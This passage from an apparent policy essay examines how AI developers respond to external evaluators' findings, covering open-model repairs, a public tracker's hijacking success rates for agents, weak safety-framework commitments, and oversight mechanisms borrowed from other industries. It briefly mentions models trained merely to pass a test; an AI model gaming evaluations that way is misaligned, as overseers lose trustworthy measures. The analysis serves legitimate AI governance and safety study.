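Binding action is harder to hide, and the Belfer count includes only one case in more than three years. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of the whole approach, claims that an external evaluation has never forced a company to act. That one case may be an exception, but the claim is close to right. The essay blames evaluators for accepting that companies may carry on until someone else proves a system dangerous. That describes much of current practice, though the evaluators did not write the rules and most have no power to change them.

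The US government can force a response within days when it chooses to, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Responding after the weights are out

The developer of a proprietary model can fix it for all customers at once, but each person running a copy of an open model decides whether to install a corrected version.

The effect of a correction depends on whom the flaw hurts. Suppose a developer releases a new version that stops 90% of hijacking attacks on AI agents. Users have good reason to switch. If 60% of them do, and attacks are spread evenly, successful attacks fall by 54%. Now suppose the new version instead refuses 90% of requests for help with a weapon. The dangerous user is the one running the model and will keep the old copy, so the benefit may be close to zero. Both releases would be specific responses to a finding, but the second is hard to call proportionate.

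Recent results suggest that open models are worth making more resistant to attack. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers hijacked Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open Nvidia model, 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, pointed out that businesses hosting open models want reasonable behaviour built in. They would benefit immediately if Nvidia published a more resistant version.

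Someone other than the developer may also repair an open model, as Huawei and Zhejiang University did with DeepSeek's R1. The Belfer researchers counted only what the company itself had documented, so their definition would miss a fix like this. Their definition can undercount repairs to open models, and it can also credit a developer for a new version that attackers will ignore. The most important response to misuse has to come before release. In 2024, NTIA decided to monitor open weights without restricting them, which left that response to the developers.

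### What developers have promised

Companies have mostly not committed in advance to act on outside findings, so there is usually no commitment to compare their conduct with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only a little over 50%.

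One criterion is whether outsiders replicate the developer's test results. Anthropic scored 50% on it, although its policy did not require replication. An outsider who repeats the company's own test can catch an error or a flattering choice of settings, while one who runs a different test may only get a result that can't be compared with the company's.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a developer might do more than it promised. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which also tests models and would like stricter rules, but they published the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that others could check their work. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

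The wording was not much firmer by September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the current policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and of OpenAI, which provides for it "when available and feasible". These phrases cover whether outsiders will test the models, not what the company will do if they find something. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but concluded that the big developers' frameworks still had "weak teeth".

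California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It will be hard to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate," and the law may even encourage companies to promise less.

### Powers that other industries' overseers have

Brundage and colleagues observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. The Belfer Center study compares evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. American law has examples of all five kinds of mechanism.

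| Mechanism | Example from another industry | Outside evaluators of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants | Need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model |
| Response | The Transportation Department must answer the accident board's recommendations to it within 90 days | Can publish, but usually cannot demand an answer |
| Remediation | The food regulator can order a recall | Can only recommend a fix |
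| Verification | The audit oversight board decides whether an accounting firm has corrected weak quality controls | Can retest only if they can reach the new version |
| Follow-up | Carmakers report regularly on how many recalled vehicles they have repaired | Have no fixed schedule for checking again |

Most of the powers in the middle column belong to regulators. The accident board, which investigates plane and train crashes, is closer to an AI evaluator because it cannot order anyone to do anything. But it can compel evidence, and the department must say in writing whether it will adopt each recommendation and why. AI testers could have a similar right without becoming regulators.

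*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI systems, proposes giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and test methods, contest findings and get answers from the supervising authority. Existing and planned audit duties are narrower. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor checks compliance with the law and need not follow up on other testers' findings.

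Requiring companies to respond to adverse findings is easier to defend than requiring them to fix every problem reported. Tests of AI are much less settled than tests for salmonella, and a company forced to repair every adverse result might train its model just to pass that test. A company that only had to respond could reject a flawed finding and give reasons that other evaluators could examine.

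The rules for accounting firms also suggest a way to deal with secrecy. When the oversight board criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction. An AI evaluator could likewise report a flaw in confidence, set a deadline, retest the model and then announce whether the fix worked, without describing the attack. The deadline would need to be much shorter than a year, since AI companies may replace a model within months.

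This would work well for closed models, and for open ones if the deadline came before release. After an open model's release, publishing an unfixed flaw would warn the people who run the model, but it would also tell attackers which old copies to keep. Drug regulation is therefore a better comparison for open models than food recalls, because a company has to satisfy the regulator before it sells a new medicine.
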